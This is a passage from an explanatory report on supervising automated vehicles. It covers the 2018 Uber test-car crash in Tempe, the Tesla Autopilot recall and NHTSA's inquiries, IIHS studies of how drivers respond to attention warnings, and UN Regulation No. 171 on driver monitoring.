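Regulators in Britain and China remain open to these systems. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* sets out how Britain lists approved cars, and a 2024 law there will give the person in the driver's seat immunity for how a self-driving car drives. China approved its first two Level 3 models for restricted use in December 2025, and tests have spread since then. Volkswagen obtained permission for road trials in Hefei in October 2026 (Vimal, 2026, *Volkswagen cleared for Level 3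 autonomous driving trials in China*). In December, TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026) reported that BYD had several cars on the road under its new permit. These permits are for testing, and private buyers in China cannot yet count on getting the same system.

Mercedes is working on a successor for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h), which WardsAuto says will need duplicate steering, braking and power systems. Meanwhile, Mercedes and BMW are both selling Level 2 features. BMW's replacement costs €1,450 and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h. DeMattia reports in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* that Mercedes plans a hands-free system for American motorways in spring 2027. S&P Global Mobility (2026) expects these supervised systems to grow much faster than Level 3 until 2030.

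## One person watching a test car: the Uber crash in Tempe

A safety driver in a test car may get no takeover request, so they have to notice a danger, judge that the car won't deal with it, and act. On the night of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road away from any crossing. No self-driving car had killed a pedestrian before. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car and looking down.

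The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber had added its own sensors and software to the car, a Volvo XC90. On routes Uber had mapped in advance, the software handled lane changes, turns and traffic lights. Uber was aiming for driverless operation, but during testing the safety driver had to keep watch throughout.

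### The last six seconds

Vasquez had been on public roads for 39 minutes and was on her second lap of an 11.2-mile (18 km) loop. The car was doing 44 mph (71 km/h) in the right-hand lane when its radar first detected Herzberg, who was crossing from the left.

| Seconds before impact | What the software took Herzberg for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction; outside the car's path |
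| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane, or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the software changed its classification, it discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. Instead, it based her predicted path on what that type of object usually does. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along its lane and that an unknown object would stay put.

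The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to expect people to cross the road away from crossings. Uber left this hazard largely to its safety drivers, whom it trained to handle it using motorised dummies on a closed course. Drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing this way.

### The one-second delay

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the object. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software recognised an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation where the car could avoid a collision only by braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or increasing its braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The safety driver could take over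 during that second, but the car did not signal that the delay had begun.

After the delay, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. In Tempe it was too late for that, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently with 0.2 seconds left. Vasquez took hold of the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h) and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

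Uber had added the delay to stop the car from braking violently for hazards that did not exist. The concern was reasonable. Uber's records for the 18 months before the crash list 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. Needless hard braking could have caused more of these collisions. But when the hazard was real, the delay meant that only the safety driver could brake, when there was least time to do it. In terms of the earlier formula for risk, Uber had reduced false alarms by raising the chance that the system would pass a real hazard to a person.

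Even if the car had begun braking 1.2 seconds before impact, without the delay, a rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests it would still have hit Herzberg at about 33 mph (53 km/h), because Uber limited how quickly its braking could increase. Uber later raised that limit fourfold, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph (37 km/h). In 2011, Brian Tefft estimated for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety that a pedestrian's average risk of death is 10% when hit at 23 mph, 25% at 32 mph and 50% at 42 mph.

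The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking could also detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might have interfered with each other, and the brake module could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, assuming perfect sensors and a driver who did nothing. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre, recreated the crash on a track and found that the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

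### From two people to one

When Vasquez began training in 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat in the driver's seat and watched the road. The other used a laptop to check what the system had detected and note anything unusual. That autumn, Uber gave both jobs to the driver. It told the NTSB that this let it run more cars, and that a new tablet had made the notes simple enough for one person. Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) reports that some employees heard the reason was to spread labour costs over more miles. Uber says cost was not a factor.

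The second person, whom the change treated as a note-taker, also watched the road and, as the NTSB noted, served as a reminder to the driver of what the job was. Two operators whom Uber fired for taking photographs at work told Wired that they would not have done it with a colleague beside them. On his first day alone, one of them reported himself for taking a picture at a red light. His managers then showed him video of himself still typing after the car had moved off, which he did not remember doing.

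The driver now had to "tag" events on the tablet, such as a stopped school bus or an odd manoeuvre by the car. Uber limited tagging in a moving car to one or two touches and told drivers to wait until it was safe. These rules depended on a brief glance away doing no harm and on drivers picking the right moment. But after a driver took over, the tablet showed two icons for only ten seconds, when the driver might most need to watch the road. Tagging did not directly cause the Tempe crash. Vasquez had tagged one takeover about 19 minutes earlier, and the tablet required no input from her after that.

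The routes were also repetitive. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe loop about 50,000 times, and Vasquez had completed it 73 times in autonomous mode. Test mileage was a sign of progress in a secretive industry, and former employees told Wired that managers pressed them to "crush miles". By late 2017 the company said it was covering 84,000 miles (135,000 km) a week. Repeating a mapped route is an easy way to accumulate miles, but it relies on drivers staying attentive after dozens of laps.

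A camera in each car filmed the driver, so Uber could have checked on its operators. The Tempe centre had 254 operators and 16 supervisors. Supervisors usually looked at the video only after someone reported a possible violation. One supervisor told Wired that managers did not want operators to feel spied on. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, retrained nine and fired nine. With so few checks, the true number could have been much higher. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's video before the crash. She had received a performance award for late 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

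Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers to say that some of the car division's drivers seemed poorly trained. He urged Uber to put a second operator back in every car and to run far fewer cars.

### What happens to a safety driver's attention

Google had already seen the problem in 2013, when it let employees commute in self-driving prototypes and told them to watch the road. Wired reports that they typed on their phones, curled their eyelashes and slept. Google ended the experiment within weeks and decided to aim for cars that needed no driver.

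Vasquez looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for nearly 11 minutes, or 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds and came on her first lap, on the same stretch of road where the crash later happened. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds.

This pattern does not fit the vigilance decrement well, because the operator was already looking away early in the drive. The NTSB also found no evidence of fatigue. It called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which is more plausible because she had looked away for 26 seconds on an earlier lap without incident.

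Other safety drivers do get tired. *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* describes an experiment in which people on their usual sleep schedules felt sleepier, reacted more slowly and drifted into sleep more often when they supervised a self-driving car than when they drove. *Electrophysiological frequency domain analysis of driver passive fatigue under automated driving conditions* tested the hypothesis that passive fatigue, the tiredness that comes from having too little to do, sets in after about 40 minutes of low workload.

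If 40 minutes is about right, Uber's working hours were far too long. Its drivers could spend up to ten hours a day at the wheel and had to take a break only after four and a half hours, although Uber recommended one every two and a half. European Union law sets the same limit on driving without a break for lorry drivers, but they have to steer. After the crash, Uber cut time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a compulsory break after two. Even then, a driver would be passively tired for more than half of each two-hour stint. There is little direct research on how long a safety driver's shift should be.

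Safety drivers can react quickly when the car alerts them. In a 2016 analysis of test reports from California, Vinayak Dixit, Sai Chand and Divya Nair found that drivers took 0.83 seconds on average to respond when the automation disengaged, and that reaction times rose with miles travelled. But Vasquez's car gave no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact. A driver in that position has to find the hazard unaided, which takes longer than responding to an alert.

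Drivers who are watching the road may still fail to prevent a crash. In test-track experiments that Trent Victor and colleagues published in 2018, 76 ordinary drivers supervised a very reliable automated car, and reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. When the car finally failed to avoid an obstacle, 21 of them hit it while looking straight at it, and many of those drivers had expected the car to act.

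Some researchers are trying to measure more than gaze. *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023) describes a system that combines data from the driver and the vehicle into a measure of attention that could trigger a warning. The system does not cover drowsiness, so a company would still need to limit shift lengths or detect fatigue separately.

### Was it the driver or the job?

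The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, Herzberg's decision to cross there, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Tests had found methamphetamine in Herzberg's blood at a level that could have impaired her judgement.

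The Board calculated that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, as Herzberg was entering the lane to its left, and a driver who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped in time. Investigators who visited the site at night found the street lighting good enough to see Herzberg sooner than the dashcam video suggests, where she seems to emerge from darkness about two seconds before impact.

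In *Death By Uber 3*, Marc Green, who writes about human factors in accidents, objects to treating Vasquez like an ordinary motorist. He points out that the Tempe police, who judged the crash entirely avoidable, relied only on data from drivers of conventional cars. An ordinary driver brakes on seeing a pedestrian in the road, but Uber expected its operators to step in only when a collision was imminent. An operator would therefore have spent some of the 1.9 seconds waiting to see what the car did. The objection weakens the claim that any attentive safety driver would have stopped in time, but it does little to defend Vasquez, who was looking down for five of the last six seconds.

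An article on Green's website, Visual Expert, also argues that the Board contradicted itself by accepting that people monitor automation badly and then naming the human monitor as the probable cause. Under its own rules, the Board does not assign blame, but its wording suited the prosecution. Fortune (2019) reported that a prosecutor had already found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part. Vasquez, charged with negligent homicide in 2020, was the only one to face a criminal charge.

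In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) put her on supervised probation for three years and required her to pay restitution for the victims' economic losses. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez's only job had been to keep her eyes on the road, according to Newsday (2023). Her lawyer said that without a second employee in the car, a crash had been only a matter of time. He told the court that the state government, Uber, Vasquez and Herzberg all bore some responsibility, 12News reported.

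Vasquez wasn't watching the road, but it is less certain what she was looking at. Her personal phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, but it was outside the camera's view. Her lawyers said the show was playing on the passenger seat while she read work messages on a company phone on her knee. She had earlier told investigators that she was attending to the tablet, but its log recorded no alerts or touches at the time. If her lawyers were right, Uber's own messaging system distracted her, which would strengthen the case against the design of the job.

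Vasquez broke a rule she knew, and not just for a moment. Uber could not have known which driver would do this, or when, but it had caught 18 people using phones and knew that its software needed human intervention. Restoring the second operator or the Volvo's automatic braking would have reduced the risk on every loop, while replacing Vasquez with a more careful driver would have reduced it only on that one. The evidence therefore supports holding Vasquez responsible for her conduct, and holding Uber more responsible than her for the danger.

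### What Uber and the regulators changed

Uber stopped all testing on public roads after the crash and closed its Tempe operation in May 2018. It resumed that December on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h) and with two people in each car. The driver's only tasks were to watch the road and intervene, while the other person handled the tagging and acted as a second observer. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor.

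Uber's engineers removed the one-second delay, let the car brake hard even when braking could only soften a collision, and changed the radar frequencies so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, although its cars were driving much more slowly than they had in Tempe. In December 2020, Uber agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora, a rival developer.

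The NTSB recommended that Uber finish setting up a formal safety management system. It also recommended that NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, require a safety report from every company testing such cars and evaluate whether the company monitored its operators adequately. These reports were voluntary, and only 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California. NHTSA (2020) replied in March 2020. In 2021 it ordered companies to report crashes, but it can learn about a weak testing programme from those reports only after a crash.

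The Board asked Arizona to have experts review each company's plan for dealing with crashes and inattentive operators before allowing tests. An order the governor had signed 17 days before Herzberg's death required companies testing empty cars to declare that the cars could reach a safe stop by themselves, but it required no declaration from companies that put a person inside. Pennsylvania issued stricter guidance after the crash, asking for either a second operator or enhanced training for tests above 25 mph. Every company testing there at the time of the Board's report used two people.

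### Safety drivers and in-car monitors in 2025 and 2026

Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, carries paying passengers with no employee in the car, but it still uses safety drivers when it tests new vehicles or prepares to enter a new city. In August 2025, for example, New York City allowed it to test up to eight cars with a trained specialist behind the wheel. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) mentions a fatigue management programme for these workers, and in 2022 the company published a framework for preventing, monitoring and reducing fatigue during tests. Amazon's Zoox began carrying the public in Las Vegas in September 2025 in a vehicle without a steering wheel, but it also tests its software in ordinary cars with safety drivers.

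When Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, it put a safety monitor in the front passenger seat rather than the driver's seat. The monitor could order the car to stop but had no steering wheel or pedals. A monitor in this position has to spot the same hazards as a safety driver but can't steer around a pedestrian, and stopping may be the wrong response in fast traffic. That September, Tesla moved the monitor to the driver's seat for trips that included motorways. In the San Francisco Bay Area, where it had no permit for driverless service, it kept a driver at the wheel. In January 2026, it began offering some rides in Austin with no employee in the car.

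## More frequent attention warnings: the Tesla Autopilot recall

Drivers of partly automated cars have no employer to supervise them or limit their hours, so the car has to check that they are watching the road. In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, because the checks in its Autopilot system might not prevent misuse. Tesla remotely updated the cars' software to make warnings to inattentive drivers more prominent and to suspend people who repeatedly failed to respond from using the system.

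Autopilot is a Level 2 system. It combines adaptive cruise control with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Tesla intended Autosteer for motorways, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere. Tesla also sells a more capable Level 2 package, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), that handles city streets.

### Sensing a hand on the wheel

For years, Autopilot monitored attention mainly through steering torque, the twisting force a driver applies to the wheel. This method costs little because power steering already needs a torque sensor, and it works in the dark. While Autosteer holds the lane, a hand pulling slightly against its steering produces a small torque, which the software registers as the driver holding the wheel.

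An attentive driver whose hands rest lightly on the wheel may produce too little torque and receive a warning, while a driver who hangs one arm from the rim and reads a phone may receive none. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated vehicles, told Fortune (2022) that the position of a driver's hands does not indicate whether the driver is engaged or able to respond.

If the software detects too little torque for too long, it starts a series of warnings. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) describes the warnings' four stages in 2020 Model 3 cars with software from before the recall.

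| Stage | On the screen | Sound | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small grey hands on a wheel, a request to turn the wheel slightly, a flashing blue light | None | Drives on |
| 2 | Small red hands, faster flashing | One short burst | Drives on |
| 3 | Small red hands, flashing that speeds up | Two short bursts | Drives on |
| 4 | Large red hands in the centre | Continuous | Slows down and locks the driver out of Autosteer |

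The first stage lasted up to about 15 seconds and the second up to 10, although the car sometimes skipped stages. Drivers could stop the warnings by nudging the wheel, rolling one of its thumb controls or pressing a stalk. If they waited until the fourth stage, they could still take control but could not use Autosteer again until the next trip, which gave them a reason to respond sooner.

### Crashes with a hand on the wheel

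NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after a series of crashes in which Teslas using it hit vehicles stopped at emergency scenes. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) analyses 16 of these crashes, a few of which involved road maintenance trucks. In the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact.

More detailed data were available for eleven of the cars. None of their drivers took evasive action between five and two seconds before the crash, yet all eleven cars had detected hands on the wheel. Nine had given no attention warning before the final minute, and four of those had given none since the driver last switched Autopilot on. Most of these drivers had apparently met the monitoring system's requirements.

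In June 2022 NHTSA moved its investigation to a deeper stage, engineering analysis EA22002. It had reviewed 956 reported crashes when it closed the case in April 2024. It set aside 489 for reasons such as insufficient evidence or another driver's fault. Its report *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the other 467 into three groups. In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. In 145, the car left a wet or slippery road. In the remaining 111, the car left the road after the driver accidentally cancelled Autosteer.

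The accidental cancellations are partly a side effect of using the steering wheel as a sensor. A firm pull on the wheel switched Autosteer off but left the cruise control on, so the car kept its speed while nobody steered. A driver responding to a warning could cause this by nudging the wheel too hard. Of the 55 of these crashes that NHTSA examined in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the cancellation.

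The frontal crashes were the deadliest, with 14 deaths. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how long the hazard was visible in 109 of them. Drivers could have seen it for at least five seconds in 59 crashes and at least ten seconds in 19. In 135 crashes with usable records of the driver's response, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

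NHTSA concluded that Tesla had combined a weak check on drivers with a system that let them do too little, which made Autopilot an outlier among Level 2 systems. More warnings would not fix some of the problems it criticized. Autopilot resisted drivers who tried to steer and switched Autosteer off if they persisted, whereas the rival systems in NHTSA's tests let drivers steer and then resumed on their own. The agency also thought the name "Autopilot" encouraged people to trust the car too much.

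These crashes do not show whether people crash more often with Autopilot than without it. Tesla receives automatic reports mainly of crashes that set off airbags or similar equipment, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that police record. Hitting a visible hazard doesn't prove that the driver was looking away. Some drivers in the track experiments by Victor and colleagues were watching the obstacle they hit. They would have left the same record of late braking as a distracted driver, and an attention warning would have prompted them to watch the road when they were already doing so.

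### What the recall changed

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), submitted to NHTSA, states that the company did not agree with the agency's analysis but chose to recall the cars to resolve the investigation. It describes the defect as controls that "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse".

NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, lists the five parts of the remedy. Tesla enlarged the text of the warnings and moved them higher on the screen in the Model 3 and Model Y. It monitored drivers more closely just after they switched Autopilot on. It made the attention requirements stricter as the car approached traffic lights and other controls away from motorways. It also gave drivers the option of starting Autopilot with one pull of the stalk instead of two. With this setting, an accidental pull on the steering wheel cancels the cruise control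 as well, so the car slows noticeably.

The fifth part was a one-week suspension. A driver could receive a strike for letting a warning escalate or for needing frequent warnings. Three strikes made a "strikeout", in which the car forced Autopilot off. The suspension began after three or five strikeouts, depending on whether the car had a usable cabin camera. By that description, a driver could collect nine strikes, or 15 in some cars, before losing the feature for the week.

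More prominent warnings and penalties can work only if the car detects that the driver is inattentive. They could have helped a driver who overlooked a small grey icon, but they would have done little for most of the drivers in the emergency-scene crashes, because their cars had registered hands on the wheel and so would not have triggered the warnings.

Tesla could install the remedy over the air. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 cars as remedied by January 2026, or 98.8% of those recalled. Recalls that require a garage visit rarely come close to that rate. However, the figure measures installations, not whether drivers paid more attention.

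### The inquiry into the remedy

On the day it closed EA22002, NHTSA opened a second inquiry, RQ24009, into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) counts 20 crashes, none with recorded injuries, in cars that already had the new software. Nine were frontal crashes, six involved a loss of grip and five happened after the driver accidentally cancelled Autosteer, so all three types of crash still occurred after the remedy.

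Twenty crashes in four and a half months do not reliably show an improvement over the 216 that NHTSA had placed in the same groups over roughly the year to August 2023. Cars received the software at different times, the count of 20 was preliminary, and nobody outside Tesla knew how many miles drivers had covered with the remedy installed. In its letter, NHTSA asked for that mileage week by week, along with the numbers of warnings, strikes and suspensions. The agency could use those figures to calculate crash rates before and after the remedy.

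The agency had also tested the new software at its research centre and found no difference from the old software in when warnings began if the cabin camera was covered. It noted that the one-pull setting was off by default in cars already on the road, and that drivers could switch it on and off, even while driving. Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of the closer monitoring that followed activation. In its letter, the agency asked Tesla to explain this change but did not specify whether it made the monitoring stricter or looser.

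Phil Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried to do as little as possible. The opt-in setting and the covered-camera test support his view, although they don't show how much the other changes achieved. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion by December 2026, more than two and a half years after it opened the inquiry.

### Tesla's later changes to monitoring

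Before the recall, Tesla had experimented with prompting drivers less often. In July 2023, NHTSA ordered the company to explain a hidden setting that let people use Autopilot for long periods without being prompted to touch the wheel. The agency warned that this could make drivers less attentive.

In 2024 Tesla began to drop these requests openly in Full Self-Driving. From version 12.4, the car relied mainly on the cabin camera and stopped requiring drivers to nudge the wheel while the camera showed them looking ahead. If the camera didn't have a clear view of the driver's eyes, the car went back to checking for input on the wheel as well. The change demanded less of drivers but did not necessarily weaken the check, because where a driver is looking is better evidence of attention than a hand on the wheel.

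Tesla's later relaxation of its monitoring is harder to defend. In December 2025, its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on X that the latest version would allow texting, depending on the surrounding traffic. Nearly every American state bans texting while driving, and a Level 2 driver has to watch the road throughout. Musk has argued that strict monitoring makes people switch the automation off, text while steering with a knee and then switch it on again. Some drivers probably do this, but that is a reason to detect phone use during manual driving too, and Tesla's cars already have the camera for it.

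NHTSA's letter excludes Full Self-Driving from RQ24009, so the inquiry will not settle whether this newer monitoring works. The exclusion has become more important since January 2026, when Tesla stopped including Autosteer with new cars in the United States and Canada, because buyers who want automated steering now have to pay for Full Self-Driving.

NHTSA has responded to problems with the newer system through separate investigations. Associated Press' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026) describes one begun in late 2025 into 58 incidents in which Teslas reportedly broke traffic laws while using self-driving technology. In June 2026 the agency opened another after a Model 3 drove into a house near Houston and killed a woman inside. The driver told police he had been using the automated driving feature, but its role in the crash was unclear.

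### A month with Autopilot

The best evidence of how people adapt to the warnings comes from the study by Mueller and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They lent 2020 Model 3s to 14 people for a month each. None had used partial automation before, and all received an hour and a half of training. The researchers filmed the drivers and examined their behaviour during each warning and for ten seconds before and after it.

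The participants drove 12,161 miles (19,600 km) with Autopilot on and received 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. All but 72 ended at the first, silent stage. The researchers estimated how often each kind of warning occurred each week.

| Week | Warnings that ended at stage 1, per 1,000 miles | Warnings that escalated, per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 |
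| 4 | 331 | 1.5 |

By the fourth week, the rate of first-stage warnings had risen by 26% and the rate of escalations had fallen by 64%. Escalations were rare, so the estimate of their fall is imprecise, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 83%.

Drivers' behaviour around the warnings suggests that escalations did not fall because drivers were watching the road more closely. The share of time with both hands off the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in the fourth week than in the first. The shares of time spent looking away from both the road and the screen, and on activities unrelated to driving, were each nine points higher. Those who let go of the wheel after a warning did so about a second sooner. Drivers seem to have learned how long they could ignore the road before the warnings escalated, and how little they had to do to make a warning stop.

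Drivers ended about two-thirds of the warnings by nudging the wheel, occasionally with a knee. In *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (IIHS, 2024), the institute's president, David Harkey, says people trained to think that paying attention means nudging the wheel regularly will do exactly that.

The sensor also triggered warnings for drivers who were following the instructions. In 52% of the first-stage warnings where the video showed the driver's hands, at least one hand was on the wheel when the warning began. Some of these drivers may still have been daydreaming or looking at a phone, so the figure measures failures to detect a hand, not needless warnings to attentive drivers.

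The first-stage warning could take a driver's eyes off the road. It appeared only on the central screen, because a Model 3 has no display behind the wheel. Drivers looked at the road or mirrors for 77% of the ten seconds before a warning but only 56% of the time during it, while the share of time spent looking at the screen rose from 12% to 32%. The average warning lasted only about three seconds, but drivers received one every few minutes.

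Only four of the 14 participants had lockouts, and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the last, which suggests that losing Autopilot for the rest of a trip taught these drivers to respond to the warnings. Three of the four tried to switch Autopilot back on after a lockout, in two cases within two seconds. They may have misunderstood the message or hoped that it didn't apply.

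Mueller and colleagues conclude that escalating warnings change behaviour. Their study had no comparison group without warnings and did not analyse attention over whole trips, so it can't show how much worse the drivers would have been without them. The participants were also new users, 12 of them men, and their cars did not use the cabin camera to monitor them. The recall's stricter version might produce different habits.

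### A month with Pilot Assist

*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), a second IIHS study, compared automated with manual driving. Twenty-nine people each drove a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car's Pilot Assist system also used a torque sensor to check for hands on the wheel. Volvo's dealers updated the software twice during the research, so the team split the participants into three groups. Ten drove before either update, and ten drove after the first, which improved the lane centring. The last nine drove after the second, which added a picture of hands on a wheel, a change of colour from amber to red and increasingly urgent tones.

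Drivers in all three groups did other things, such as eating or using a phone, more often with Pilot Assist on than when driving manually. The first two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third group, which had the most insistent warnings, was distracted from the start. According to IIHS, that group was distracted for more than 30% of its time with Pilot Assist throughout the month.

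This does not show that stronger warnings made drivers behave worse. For the last group, the researchers had recruited people who drove a lot on motorways, and their training had emphasised the system's benefits, whereas earlier participants had heard more about its limits. Reagan said the team could not attribute the differences to the software. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, another account of the same trial, describes the third group's immediate distraction as unexpected and as an even stronger argument for monitoring that ensures drivers pay attention to the road.

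Across all driving on large roads, automated or not, participants in every group had both hands off the wheel less than 1% of the time, but they spent between 12% and 23% of the time on tasks that occupied their eyes and hands. Even a perfect hand sensor would have detected almost none of this distraction, because a driver can hold a phone in one hand and the wheel in the other.

Drivers also became less attentive in an earlier trial with the same model. According to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, drivers using Pilot Assist became more than twice as likely to appear disengaged over a month.

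### When half the warnings are false

A monitor that seems accurate can still give many needless warnings, because most drivers are attentive most of the time. Suppose that drivers are inattentive in 5% of ten-second intervals. The monitor catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of the attentive ones. In 2,000 intervals, about five and a half hours of driving, the results would be:

- 100 inattentive intervals, of which the monitor flags 90 and misses 10
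- 1,900 attentive intervals, of which it flags 95

The driver receives 185 warnings, and 95 of them, or 51%, are false. In general,

share of false warnings = f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + dp]

where p is the share of intervals in which the driver is inattentive, d is the share of those that the monitor detects, and f is the share of attentive intervals that it flags by mistake.

If the warnings make drivers more attentive, a larger share of the warnings will be false, and the drivers who improve most will have the most reason to think that the monitor is broken. If the driver improves so much that he or she is inattentive in only 2% of intervals, the monitor will give 36 correct warnings and 98 false ones, so 73% will be false.

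Making the monitor stricter has a similar drawback. If it catches 95% of the original inattentive intervals but flags 10% of the attentive ones, it finds five more lapses and gives 95 more false warnings. If it instead flagged only 1% of the attentive intervals and still caught 90% of the inattentive ones, 19 of its 109 warnings would be false. A better sensor therefore keeps warnings more credible than a lower threshold does. However, the calculation treats all lapses as equal, and an engineer might reasonably accept many false warnings to catch a driver who has fallen asleep.

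### Do drivers put up with it?

In an IIHS survey reported by Automotive Fleet, some users of partial automation found the attention reminders annoying, but the vast majority considered them helpful and felt safer with them. Most also accepted lockouts, although some confused them with a temporary suspension of the system. People who had stopped using the feature because of its warnings would be less likely to appear in a survey of users.

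Most owners also seem to tolerate camera monitoring. Cox, Teoh and Cicchino (2025), in *Subaru drivers’ experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system*, surveyed 3,475 people whose cars can monitor them for distraction and drowsiness even in manual driving, and 87% said they had the system on for most or all of their trips. The figure is self-reported, and the remaining 13% may include some of the drivers who most need monitoring.

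If annoyed drivers stop using partial automation, the loss in safety may be small. Mueller and colleagues class partial automation as a convenience and warn against assuming that it prevents crashes the way automatic emergency braking does. Drivers who steer for themselves can still have emergency braking. The Volvo participants were also less distracted when driving manually, which supports using lockouts for people who persistently look away. The lockout carries some risk, because if the driver doesn't respond, the car slows down in traffic before the driver takes over.

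There is less evidence that a warning restores attention in the moment. In the Autopilot study, drivers who had let a warning escalate looked at the road for 62% of the ten seconds before the warning and 50% of the ten seconds after it ended. They spent almost as much time on other activities afterwards as before. The researchers could code gaze in only 30 of the 72 escalations, and the changes could be due to chance, but the data don't suggest that the alarms made drivers look up and keep watching.

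Designers can also try to keep drivers involved so that they need fewer warnings. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes a survey of people whose cars had partial automation that either allowed small steering corrections or switched off when they tried to make them. Those who could share the steering were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations most people would find unnerving. Although the survey recorded intentions rather than behaviour, it supports NHTSA's objection that Autopilot resisted drivers' steering. The recall left that resistance largely unchanged.

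### UN Regulation No. 171

The United States has no federal standard for monitoring Level 2 drivers, so NHTSA has to find a defect in cars already on the road before it can demand a change. Countries that apply UN Regulation No. 171 can check the monitoring before a car goes on sale. The regulation took effect in September 2024 under the same agreement as Regulation 157 and covers "driver control assistance systems", its term for partial automation.

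The regulation requires the car to monitor where drivers are looking as well as whether they are holding the wheel. Except at very low speeds, the car must warn drivers to put their hands back on the wheel no later than five seconds after they let go. An older steering regulation, No. 79, allowed 15 seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car must escalate its warnings and eventually stop. Manufacturers must also prevent drivers who repeatedly stop paying attention from switching the system back on, and they may not mislead customers about what it can do. Later amendments allow hands-free driving on motorways, where the car has to rely on monitoring the driver's eyes.

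The Autopilot crashes showed that drivers could avoid warnings by keeping a hand on the wheel without watching the road. Checking their eyes closes this gap. The five-second limit also shortens the time drivers can be inattentive between warnings. But a torque sensor that often misses a light grip would give more false warnings under such a short limit, so manufacturers have good reason to fit steering wheels that detect touch directly.

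## Eye-tracking cameras and hands-free driving: two Ford BlueCruise crashes

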